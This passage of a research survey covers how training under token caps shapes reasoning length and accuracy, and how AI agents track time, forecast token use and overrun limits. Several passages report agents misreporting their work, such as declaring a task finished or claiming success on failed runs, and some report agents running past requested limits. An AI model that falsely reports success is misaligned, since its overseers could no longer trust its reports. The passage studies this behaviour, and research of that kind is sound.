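Developers have published little about how they train these settings. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), on two openly released models, covers the training in three sentences. A keyword in the prompt sets one of three reasoning levels, and higher levels produce longer reasoning on average. The card doesn't describe the training data or the reward.

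Two other developers have disclosed more. *K2-V2* (2025) describes teaching a model three effort levels entirely through supervised examples generated with gpt-oss-120b. The Korean company Naver used Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards. Its *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) reports training for about 300 steps on exact lengths and 100 on maximum lengths, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. An effort setting on a commercial model therefore isn't evidence that its developer rewarded the model for keeping to a budget.

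### Whether lower effort produces answers earlier

A lower setting could help a user with a deadline in two ways. The model might reason more efficiently and have a better answer after any given number of tokens, or it might reason much as before and stop sooner. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) distinguished between these possibilities by interrupting models at chosen points and recording their top answer. They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

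For the two gpt-oss models, low- and medium-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than answers from high-effort runs interrupted at the same length on the same question. This comparison favours lower effort, however, because each high-effort run was interrupted at the length where the lower-effort run had finished on its own.

They therefore also compared the runs at a fixed 512 tokens, where lower effort scored 2.8 to 19.0 points higher. Most of that gap came from questions on which the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run hadn't. On questions where both were still reasoning, the differences were small, went in both directions and could all have been due to chance. Lower effort helped mainly by making the model commit to an answer sooner, and high effort could be more accurate when it had time to finish.

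Telling a model its token limit had less effect. When Carlon and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B and also asked it to be concise, its reasoning became 12% to 17% shorter. The size of the limit hardly mattered, since raising it from 512 tokens to 16,384 increased the median length on GPQA Diamond from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. Asking for concise reasoning and an early usable answer worked better, with a gain of 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens. The gain was 2.7 points on questions where both runs were still unfinished, so this instruction changed the reasoning itself as well as when the model stopped.

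## Training under a fixed cap on response length

A rollout cap is a limit that no response can exceed, unlike the stated budgets in the previous section, which models could overrun. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company JetBrains, measured how training under such a cap affects a model's thinking. The study used three models with four to five billion active parameters: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B.

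The researchers trained each model with GRPO for 300 steps on the mathematics problems used to train DeepScaleR. A correct, finished answer received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0, with no length penalty and no KL penalty. The caps on response length ranged from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and they ran each setting three times.

### Better at the cap, worse far above it

The test was the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with room for up to 64,000 tokens. To find the accuracy at a smaller limit, the researchers counted only the right answers that the model had finished within that limit. In the table, the largest limit is 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the other two.

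| Model and training cap | Mean length, before / after | Accuracy at the cap, before / after | Accuracy at the largest limit, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 | 27,320 / 4,970 | 1.1% / 35.9% | 78.3% / 48.1% |
| Qwen, 8,000 | 27,320 / 6,220 | 7.8% / 50.2% | 78.3% / 53.7% |
| Gemma, 1,000 | 6,850 / 1,050 | 0.0% / 10.9% | 41.1% / 16.3% |
| Gemma, 2,000 | 6,850 / 1,900 | 1.1% / 15.9% | 41.1% / 20.6% |
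| Nemotron, 1,000 | 6,110 / 1,010 | 3.3% / 26.7% | 59.4% / 34.1% |
| Nemotron, 2,000 | 6,110 / 1,970 | 23.3% / 35.9% | 59.4% / 46.3% |

Qwen trained with a 4,000-token cap gained 34.8 percentage points when tested at that length but lost 30.2 at 64,000 tokens. Testing only at the training cap would have missed the loss. In all 18 runs, the trained model was ahead at the cap, but the untrained model overtook it somewhere between two and eight times that length.

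When the limit is raised above the training cap, the original model's responses keep getting longer and more accurate, while the trained model's length and accuracy level off. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization. The trained model still goes past the cap on some responses, though. Qwen's accuracy rose by another 12 points when it could exceed the 4,000-token cap, and its average lengths at the different limits imply that at least 30% of its responses did so.

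The effect also appeared outside mathematics training, when the researchers trained the models on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles of many kinds. After this training, Qwen's AIME score rose by 31.1 points at 4,000 tokens and fell by 25.0 at 64,000. Nemotron's score barely rose at its 2,000-token cap but fell by 10.6 points at 16,000.

### Two pressures on length

Truncation pushed these models to finish sooner. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the untrained Qwen solved 77% of the training problems, but 79% of its responses ran past 8,000 tokens. If both figures describe the same responses, at least 56% of them were correct but too long for the 8,000-token cap. Training scored those as failures and reinforced the few responses that reached a correct answer within the cap.

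Below the cap, the reward for correctness instead favors longer responses wherever more thinking still improves accuracy. Together, the two pressures should bring responses near the cap on hard problems, and they did settle roughly there. Qwen also produced longer reasoning and more accurate answers under the larger cap.

The experiment gives much better evidence for the first pressure than for the second. All three models started with responses far longer than their caps, so the results show lengths falling towards a cap but don't show them growing to reach one. Lengths could also have stopped falling near the cap just because few responses were still being cut off.

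With larger caps, responses often level off well below the limit. A version of Qwen that the researchers trained with a 16,000-token cap averaged about 10,600 tokens on AIME. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model called Light-R1 levelled off at about 9,000 tokens per response during training under a 24,000-token cap, and DAPO at about 5,000 under a 16,000-token cap. A model that recognises its own solutions would behave this way, as in the earlier worked example.

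### Finishing sooner or thinking differently

Part of the gain at the cap comes from learning to finish within it. To measure this, Zavidnyi and colleagues interrupted the untrained Qwen at about 4,000 tokens, closed its reasoning and asked for an answer. This raised its accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond from 4% to 60%, close to the 67% that the model trained at that cap reached without interruption. On AIME, a mathematics competition, interrupting raised accuracy only to 9%, far below the trained model's 36%. So on the science questions, training mostly taught the model to stop and answer, while on competition mathematics it also taught the model to make more progress in the same number of tokens.

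The researchers then tried to lengthen the trained model's responses by removing its final answer, adding the word "Wait" and having it continue, up to four times. Responses to AIME problems grew by about 2,600 tokens, but accuracy at the 64,000-token limit didn't change. They conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning rather than merely teaching it to stop early.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The lengthened responses still averaged under 8,000 tokens, while the original model used more than 27,000. Adding "Wait" to a finished solution also prompts the model to check its work, which may have little in common with the original model's long exploration. As with pacing on Countdown, the model could still have the ability but not use it.

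The loss was much smaller on tasks where long thinking had helped less. When allowed 64,000 tokens, Qwen trained with an 8,000-token cap lost 2.2 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Its average response fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 on GPQA Diamond and from 38,320 to 8,310 on LiveCodeBench. A user would probably welcome that trade-off. Nemotron trained with a 2,000-token cap even gained 4 points on GPQA Diamond.

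Stating the cap in the prompt didn't give users control over length. The untrained Qwen still wrote 23,400 tokens when the prompt included a sentence giving it a limit of 4,000. When the researchers trained a version with that sentence in every prompt and cut off its responses at 4,000 tokens, the sentence shortened its responses at test time from 5,600 tokens to 2,500, but accuracy fell from 52.2% to 38.3%. Each model trained this way had only one cap in its training prompts, so it couldn't learn to adjust its length to different caps.

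### Changing one part of the training at a time

The researchers repeated the 8,000-token Qwen training to find the cause, changing one thing in each run. The last two rows of the table show runs that used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses instead of reinforcement learning.

| Training | AIME accuracy at 8,000 tokens | AIME accuracy at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
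| Standard GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | 43.3% | 54.6% |
| Truncated responses left out | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Overlength penalty | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Forced answers | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| KL penalty, 0.001 | 47.1% | 56.2% |
| KL penalty, 0.01 | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short responses | 7.8% | 83.0% |
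| Fine-tuning on artificially cut responses | 18.5% | 40.4% |

Each row is a single run, and most figures have a margin of error of 5 to 11 points, so small differences between rows mean little.

Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by response length, gave nearly the same result as standard GRPO, so the division is not the main cause here.

Leaving truncated responses out of the update helped surprisingly little. It removes the direct penalty for being cut off, but training can still reinforce only correct responses that are shorter than the cap. An overlength penalty that grew from 0 to 1 over the last 512 tokens before the cap lowered accuracy at both limits, although it raised accuracy at 4,000 tokens from 22.7% to 27.2%.

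Forcing an answer at the cap almost undid the cap's shortening of responses. When a response reached 8,000 tokens, the software closed the reasoning and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to answer, then scored the answer as usual. The model no longer had to finish by itself to earn a reward, and it still thought at length when given more tokens. The gain at 8,000 tokens also disappeared. But the test didn't force answers, so a model that had learned to have an answer ready by the cap would get no credit for it. Testing this model with forced answers would show whether it had learned anything useful.

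Only 24% of the untrained model's responses to GSM8K problems ran past the cap, and the model trained on those problems kept most of its accuracy at 64,000 tokens. The researchers attribute this to less truncation. Results from their hardest set weaken that explanation a little, because the accuracy loss at 64,000 tokens was about the same as for the DeepScaleR problems, even though 99% of responses ran past the cap, compared with 79% for DeepScaleR. GSM8K is also so easy for this model that many groups of responses must have been entirely correct and provided no training signal. The model may therefore have kept its accuracy partly because training changed it less.

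The stronger KL penalty similarly kept more of the benefit of long thinking but gave up part of the gain at the cap. On Countdown, even a coefficient ten times as large hadn't preserved the model's pacing. The GSM8K run and the run with the stronger KL penalty both still beat the untrained model by 4 to 5 points at 32,000 tokens and fell behind only at 64,000. For a user who never allows more than 32,000 tokens, either would be an improvement at every limit above the smallest.

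The fine-tuning runs show that the effect doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In one, the model learned from correct responses that had ended by themselves within 4,000 tokens, and its long thinking remained intact. In the other, the researchers took longer responses, cut the reasoning at 4,096 tokens, asked for the answer and kept the cases where it was right. Training on these nearly halved the model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens.

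Zavidnyi and colleagues write that the cut responses and the short natural ones differ only in whether the reasoning ends naturally. They probably differ in difficulty too, since a model tends to finish quickly on easy problems. If so, only the cut responses would teach the model to stop early on problems where it would otherwise have kept reasoning. Training on short natural responses can also do harm. When Arora and Zanette fine-tuned a model on its own shortest correct responses, its accuracy on AIME collapsed.

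None of the changes kept both the full gain at the cap and the original model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens. The researchers suggest training with several caps, or making sure some long correct responses get reinforced, but they tested neither.

### Raising the cap in stages

If a low cap shortens responses, raising it should let them grow again. DeepScaleR is the best-known model trained with a rising cap. Luo, Tan and colleagues started training it with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then raised the cap to 16,000 at step 1,040 and to 24,000 at step 1,520.

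In the first stage, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 22.9% to 33%, according to the model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*. The original distilled model scores 28.8% in the developers' final comparison, so some of that rise presumably came from the model learning to finish in time. Response length dropped sharply during this stage (*SIRI*, 2025). Accuracy then rose to 38% under the second cap and 43% under the third, according to *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, the model card for a related programming model.

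These gains suggest that the model used the extra tokens, but they are weak evidence that the reward makes responses grow to fill a cap. Each increase in the cap came with more training, and, as with R1-Zero, the higher cap alone could explain part of the gain. Staged training also shortened the model's thinking overall. The finished DeepScaleR averages 9,463 tokens on AIME, well below both its last cap and the 15,484 averaged by the model it started from.

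*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which describes a method for training models to answer only when they are confident enough, offers a more direct comparison. With other training settings unchanged, raising the limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in both training and testing made a 30-billion-parameter model's responses substantially longer and raised its accuracy on AIME from 27.3% to 39.0%. However, the model may just have been using space that it would have used from the start if the limit had been higher.

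A better test would start with a model whose responses are short, train it under a cap it seldom reaches, and check whether its responses still get longer. R1-Zero's training before step 8,200 came close to this test, and its responses got longer.

Developers disagree about whether to leave truncated responses out of the update in staged training. DeepCoder's larger version trained at up to 32,000 tokens, but its LiveCodeBench score rose from 57.9% at that length to 60.6% at 64,000. Its model card credits the improvement to leaving truncated responses out. Skywork's developers tried this too, but dropped it after finding that it didn't help the model make better use of extra length in the later stages. It didn't restore much in the Qwen experiment either. Perhaps DeepCoder's cap was high enough that few good responses reached it.

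*SIRI* alternates between tight caps, which force the model to compress its reasoning, and looser caps, which give it room to explore. The hypothesis is that accuracy can rise from cycle to cycle while responses in the loose phases stay about the same length.

### Tightening the cap on purpose

A developer who wants shorter responses can use truncation deliberately. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to further train models that already reasoned at length, under a cap of 4,000, 3,000 or 2,000 tokens that was stated in the training prompt. In another version, they tightened the cap in rounds, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000. The table shows that version's results on AIME 2024, with up to 32,768 tokens available.

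| Model | Accuracy, before / after | Mean length, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.4% / 27.1% | 15,484 / 5,631 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 40.3% / 36.5% | 9,463 / 5,301 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.8% / 72.5% | 13,822 / 7,631 |

These losses are far smaller than Qwen3.5-4B's, even though the final cap was lower. On AIME, the models still thought for well over twice the length of that cap, while the smallest model averaged 1,938 tokens on the easier problems of MATH500. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that their method preserves deep thinking.

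How they chose their final models explains at least part of the difference. At the end of each round, they kept the version with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy on AIME 2022 and 2023 had dropped by no more than a tenth, so they stopped before the damage became large. The JetBrains researchers chose the version with the highest accuracy at the cap, which favors the change that later lowers accuracy. Their last versions, after 300 steps, showed the same losses. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell steeply once its average response length dropped below a certain point, which suggests what might happen with more training.

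For the two small models, tightening the cap in rounds worked better than going straight to 2,000 tokens. DeepScaleR averaged 63.2% on four mathematics benchmarks with the gradual version and 61.7% with the direct one, with responses of about the same length. The gradual version also involved more rounds of training, which may explain some of the difference. For QwQ-32B, the gradual version was slightly less accurate than the direct one.

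The researchers also trained a version of the smallest model on the same data using the length penalty from Kimi k1.5 instead of a cap. Both versions scored 27.1% on AIME, but the one trained with the cap used fewer tokens (5,631 versus 6,617). After pruning, the model used fewer hesitation phrases, such as "Wait" and "Hold on", and slightly fewer checking phrases per thousand tokens. Calculation phrases became a little more common.

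### How large the cap should be

Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, propose measuring a cap against the difficulty of the problem. They define the relative budget as

ξ = H / E[T]

The ratio ξ is H/E[T], where H is the cap in tokens and E[T] is the average number of tokens the model needs, before training, to reach its first correct solution. If that average is 4,000 tokens, a cap of 2,000 gives a ξ of 0.5 and a cap of 8,000 gives a ξ of 2.

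When ξ is close to zero, successes are so rare that training needs a very large number of rollouts. When ξ is around 1, successes are common enough to learn from, and rollouts still differ a lot in how well they do. When ξ is very large, nearly every rollout succeeds, so each round of training improves the model less.

Measurements on three small models are consistent with this. The learning signal was negligible when ξ was below about 0.8 and strongest when ξ was around 1.5 to 1.8. When the researchers then trained two of the models with GRPO under various caps, accuracy rose sharply as ξ approached 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5. They recommend a ξ between 1.5 and 2.0.

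The theory assumes a reward that is higher for earlier solutions, and Wachi and colleagues leave the ordinary right-or-wrong reward as an open problem. The difference could matter because a right-or-wrong reward varies most when half the rollouts succeed. In the earlier worked example, where each block has a 0.1 chance of success and a solution takes ten blocks on average, that happens with a cap of between six and seven blocks, or a ξ of about 0.66. At a ξ of 2, 88% of rollouts would succeed, and GRPO would have fewer failures to compare them with.

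The Qwen experiments also only partly fit the theory. The untrained model's median response was 3,744 tokens on GSM8K and 19,056 on the DeepScaleR problems, so the 8,000-token cap was about 2.2 times the median on GSM8K and 0.43 times the median on DeepScaleR. The theory predicts poor learning at the lower ratio, yet the DeepScaleR run produced the largest gain. Median response length overstates the time to a first solution because models keep writing after they have solved a problem. It also doesn't show that the set contains easier problems, from which GRPO could still learn.

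The theory also doesn't address whether a model keeps the ability to use more tokens later, which is a different goal from learning quickly under a cap. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, found that increasing the token budget in training can keep raising a model's accuracy on unfamiliar mathematical topics after its accuracy on familiar ones has stopped improving. The smallest cap that works well on problems like those in the training set may therefore be too small for the problems users bring.

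## How current agents handle time and token limits

The training experiments so far used small models on short problems. Companies now sell agents, which are language models that work on a task for minutes or hours by using tools to run programs, edit files and search the web. Software called a harness passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. If rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to ignore limits, agents might overrun deadlines or waste tokens on tasks they can't finish, though they might also do so for other reasons.

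Suppose an agent with a 30-minute limit is still working after 40 minutes. There are at least three possible explanations:

- It doesn't know how much time it has used, and takes the 40 minutes for 15.
- It can't predict how much time it needs, and at minute 25 it expected to finish in five more.
- It knows both but has no incentive to stop, because a late solution earned full reward in training and an unfinished one earned nothing.

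Rewarding only correct answers gives an agent no incentive to save time, but that may not be why it overruns. An agent that loses track of time or misjudges a task could overrun even if its training had punished every late answer.

### Losing track of time

Agents can usually work out how long they have been running from clues in their transcripts, such as file dates and the running times of tests. The August 2026 LessWrong post *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* tested this with the coding agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic. After an agent finished a task, the experimenters copied the session and asked how long the work had taken. The estimates were off by a few percent. They got worse when the model saw only a reconstructed transcript, and removing the timestamps doubled the error.

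*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a later paper from the same project, repeated the test with newer models on 23 tasks. With the time clues present, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Without them, the factor was 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Sol's and Astra's largest errors came from short science questions, where most of the run is presumably thinking. The stripped transcripts also lacked the models' hidden reasoning, so they gave little basis for an estimate. With those questions excluded, the typical factor was between 1.4 and 2.0.

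Older models in a simpler harness did much worse. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave its running time as 30 seconds on tasks that took ten minutes.

Even a current agent can lose track of time while it is thinking, when no tool output arrives. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1 to work on a hard question for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, started counting only then, and answered after 15 minutes.

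*LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) describes a harness that shows the agent the elapsed and remaining time at every turn. The agent therefore doesn't have to remember to check a timer, which the models in *Timely Machine* often failed to do. But because the harness shows the time only between turns, the agent still wouldn't get an update during ten minutes of uninterrupted thinking.

### Too many minutes, too few tokens

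Agents tend to overestimate how long a task will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents to forecast their running time on 222 tasks, then ran the tasks without a time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the actual medians were 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. In the earlier post, the gap was larger when agents had to recreate a program from its compiled version, with GPT-5.5 predicting 72 minutes on average and taking 17.5.

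*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite bias in agents' forecasts of resources other than running time, mostly tokens. The paper defines budget awareness as an agent's ability to estimate, partway through a task, how much more of a resource it will need and whether it can still finish. It tested five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B.

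The models worked in four environments. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, Search-R1 has questions that can take several searches to answer, and SWE-bench has real software bugs to fix. Warehouse is a simulated supply chain with limits on money, time and storage. Each model did 128 runs per environment, or 64 on SWE-bench. The researchers then replayed each saved run one turn at a time, told the same model how much it had used so far, and asked it to give a range for how much more it would need. The model could also answer "impossible".

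The prompt included the amount used, so the test measures prediction, not tracking. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and environment, ranges that missed were more often too low than too high at every stage of the run. (The paper's introduction says all 20.) Even on successful runs, no model's ranges contained the true figure much more than half the time. Success correlated only weakly with prediction quality, at about 0.35, so better agents weren't reliably better forecasters.

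*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents tend to underestimate their token use. Eight models inspected each of 500 SWE-bench problems, then predicted how many tokens a fix would take. All eight tended to guess too low, and their predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best. Two models used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task itself.

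The two biases can coexist if a model underestimates its own writing speed, as the LessWrong post suggests agents do. Suppose a model predicts that it will write 20,000 tokens at 20 tokens per second, which would take about 17 minutes. If it actually writes 40,000 tokens at 80 per second, it finishes in about 8 minutes, so it predicted half the tokens it used and twice the time it took. The studies also asked different questions, since AgentTime asked for a total before the work began and BAGEN asked for the remainder partway through. Nobody has yet asked the same agents for time and token forecasts on the same runs, which would show whether writing speed explains the disagreement.

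### Recognising a hopeless task

The models tested in BAGEN were slow to predict failure. On runs that failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the harness ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible". The last column below gives the share of predictions on successful runs that were wrongly "impossible".

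| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The rule would have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Savings were largest in Warehouse and on SWE-bench, and close to zero on Search-R1, where most runs were short. The Warehouse figures need some caution because the researchers set the cash targets and budgets after the runs had finished, and deliberately made half of them unreachable. A model that called such a run impossible was therefore judging a goal it had never worked towards.

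Training on supervised examples from Sokoban raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging whether a run could still succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the amount needed was harder. The model's predicted ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after supervised examples and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model learned to answer "impossible" every time or gave answers in an invalid format. The skill also transferred poorly between tasks, as models kept only 17% to 36% of their trained reward when they switched between Sokoban and Search-R1.

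This training rewarded accurate forecasts and didn't change how an agent acts, so it doesn't show whether an agent would stop if it knew it would fail.

An agent that expects to succeed has a good reason to continue even when tokens are expensive. Spending on a doomed task is therefore weak evidence that its training ignored cost. (Correctness training might itself make a model slow to call a task impossible, since giving up never earns anything, but BAGEN doesn't test that.)

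### What agents spend on failure

Agents usually use more tokens on tasks they fail than on tasks they solve. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which compares versions of a coding harness, reports an average of 697,700 tokens for unsolved tasks and 258,700 for solved ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which used a single software task, the median failed run took in 181,806 tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run.

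Token totals exaggerate the extra work in longer runs, because a harness typically sends the whole history back to the model at every turn. If each turn adds one block of text, a run of 7 turns processes 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 blocks and a run of 13 turns processes 91, which is more than three times as much text for less than twice as many turns. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, unsolved tasks took 1.8 times as many tool calls but 2.7 times as many tokens.

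Harder tasks could also cause both the failures and the higher token use, as *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) warns about its own similar result. Bai and colleagues compared token use on 230 problems that all eight models solved and 100 that none did. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens per problem on the unsolved set, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more. All the models faced the same problems, so difficulty can't explain why some persisted so much longer than others.

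They also ran each model four times on every problem and ranked the runs by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off, although the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Expensive runs more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Some may have become expensive because they had already gone wrong, but the extra tokens rarely led these runs to a correct solution.

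Some failed runs end when the agent declares its work finished, while others continue until they reach a limit. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 3,212 times and ended 97% of those runs by declaring its work finished. The time limit ended only 0.3% of all its runs. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, a model with 7 billion parameters reached its 100-step cap in 147 runs, only 15 of which counted as correct. A stronger agent tended to stop early and claim success.

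Model strength isn't the whole explanation. When GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), its failed attempts at simple household tasks also ran long, tending to approach the limit of 40 model calls. Perhaps the difference is whether an agent can see that it has failed. A robot agent can observe that an oven door is still open, but a coding agent may not have the tests that would expose its mistake. Both agents would then be working until they believe they have succeeded, much like the solve-then-stop behaviour on Countdown, but the coding agent would stop at a wrong solution.

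### Giving an agent more time

In AgentTime, agents with no limit did not run very long, even at their highest reasoning effort, which suggests they had not learned to use all the time available. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested whether agents would fill a longer period on request. They ran each task three times, telling the agent to work for "a full" number of minutes or hours, and the longest request was typically 16 times the shortest.

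| Agent | Ended within 5% of the request | Increase in running time for a 16-fold longer request | Tasks with the same score at the shortest and longest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times | 64% |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. When asked to work for the longest times, it stopped early in 89% of cases, typically after about 30% of the requested time. The requested time had much more effect on open-ended work, such as optimising a program, where there is always something left to improve. This fits a model that continues while more work seems likely to help, rather than one that always uses all its time.

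Astra kept time well but didn't always use it for work. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers classified, the agent slept after it appeared to have finished, and in 74 it ended by rechecking earlier work. It scored higher with the longest request than with the shortest on only 23% of tasks.

On the shortest requests, Fable ran over 79% of the time and Sol 91%. These overruns may not mean the agents ignored a deadline, because they were also told to complete the task as well as they could, and "a full" five minutes sounds more like a minimum than a maximum. To test deadlines, researchers would need to tell the agents that late work is worthless.

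### What would show that the reward is the cause

Developers rarely publish the full rewards they use to train commercial agents, so these observations can't by themselves show that outcome reward causes an overrun or that it is harmless. Astra may keep time well because its training rewarded doing so. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that emphasizing duration instructions in reinforcement learning could produce this skill, but they couldn't test the idea. Training for reasoning-effort settings could also affect how long an agent works.

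Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning would help show whether training makes it more persistent, but only if the measurement separates persistence from skill. *FC-SWE* (2026) reports a before-and-after comparison for a software agent. To solve at least half of 500 tasks, the base model needed up to five attempts per task and 8.22 million tokens, while a version trained with GRPO needed up to three attempts and 4.39 million tokens. The trained model used fewer tokens partly because it succeeded in fewer attempts, so the totals don't show whether it had become more or less likely to stop before solving a task.

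A better test would start with a model that already keeps to limits, as the Countdown model did before training. One copy would get no further training, a second would get reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness, and a third would get the same training but no reward for late answers. Researchers would then give all three the same tasks in the same harness, with limits assigned at random and stated as firm deadlines. The harness would have to let runs continue past the deadlines, because a hard cutoff would hide differences in how well the copies keep to them.

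The harness would also show each copy how much of its limit it had used, even during long stretches of thinking, so that losing track could not explain an overrun. At regular points, the researchers would ask a duplicate of the session whether it expected to finish in time, as BAGEN does. They would then compare how often each copy carried on despite knowing that its time was up or expecting to miss the deadline. If the copy trained only on correctness did this more often than the others, the reward would be the likely cause.

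Correctness training also makes a model solve more tasks, which changes when it stops. The comparison should therefore include tasks that none of the copies can solve. The researchers would also need to repeat each kind of training several times, because differences between the single runs on Countdown could be due to chance.
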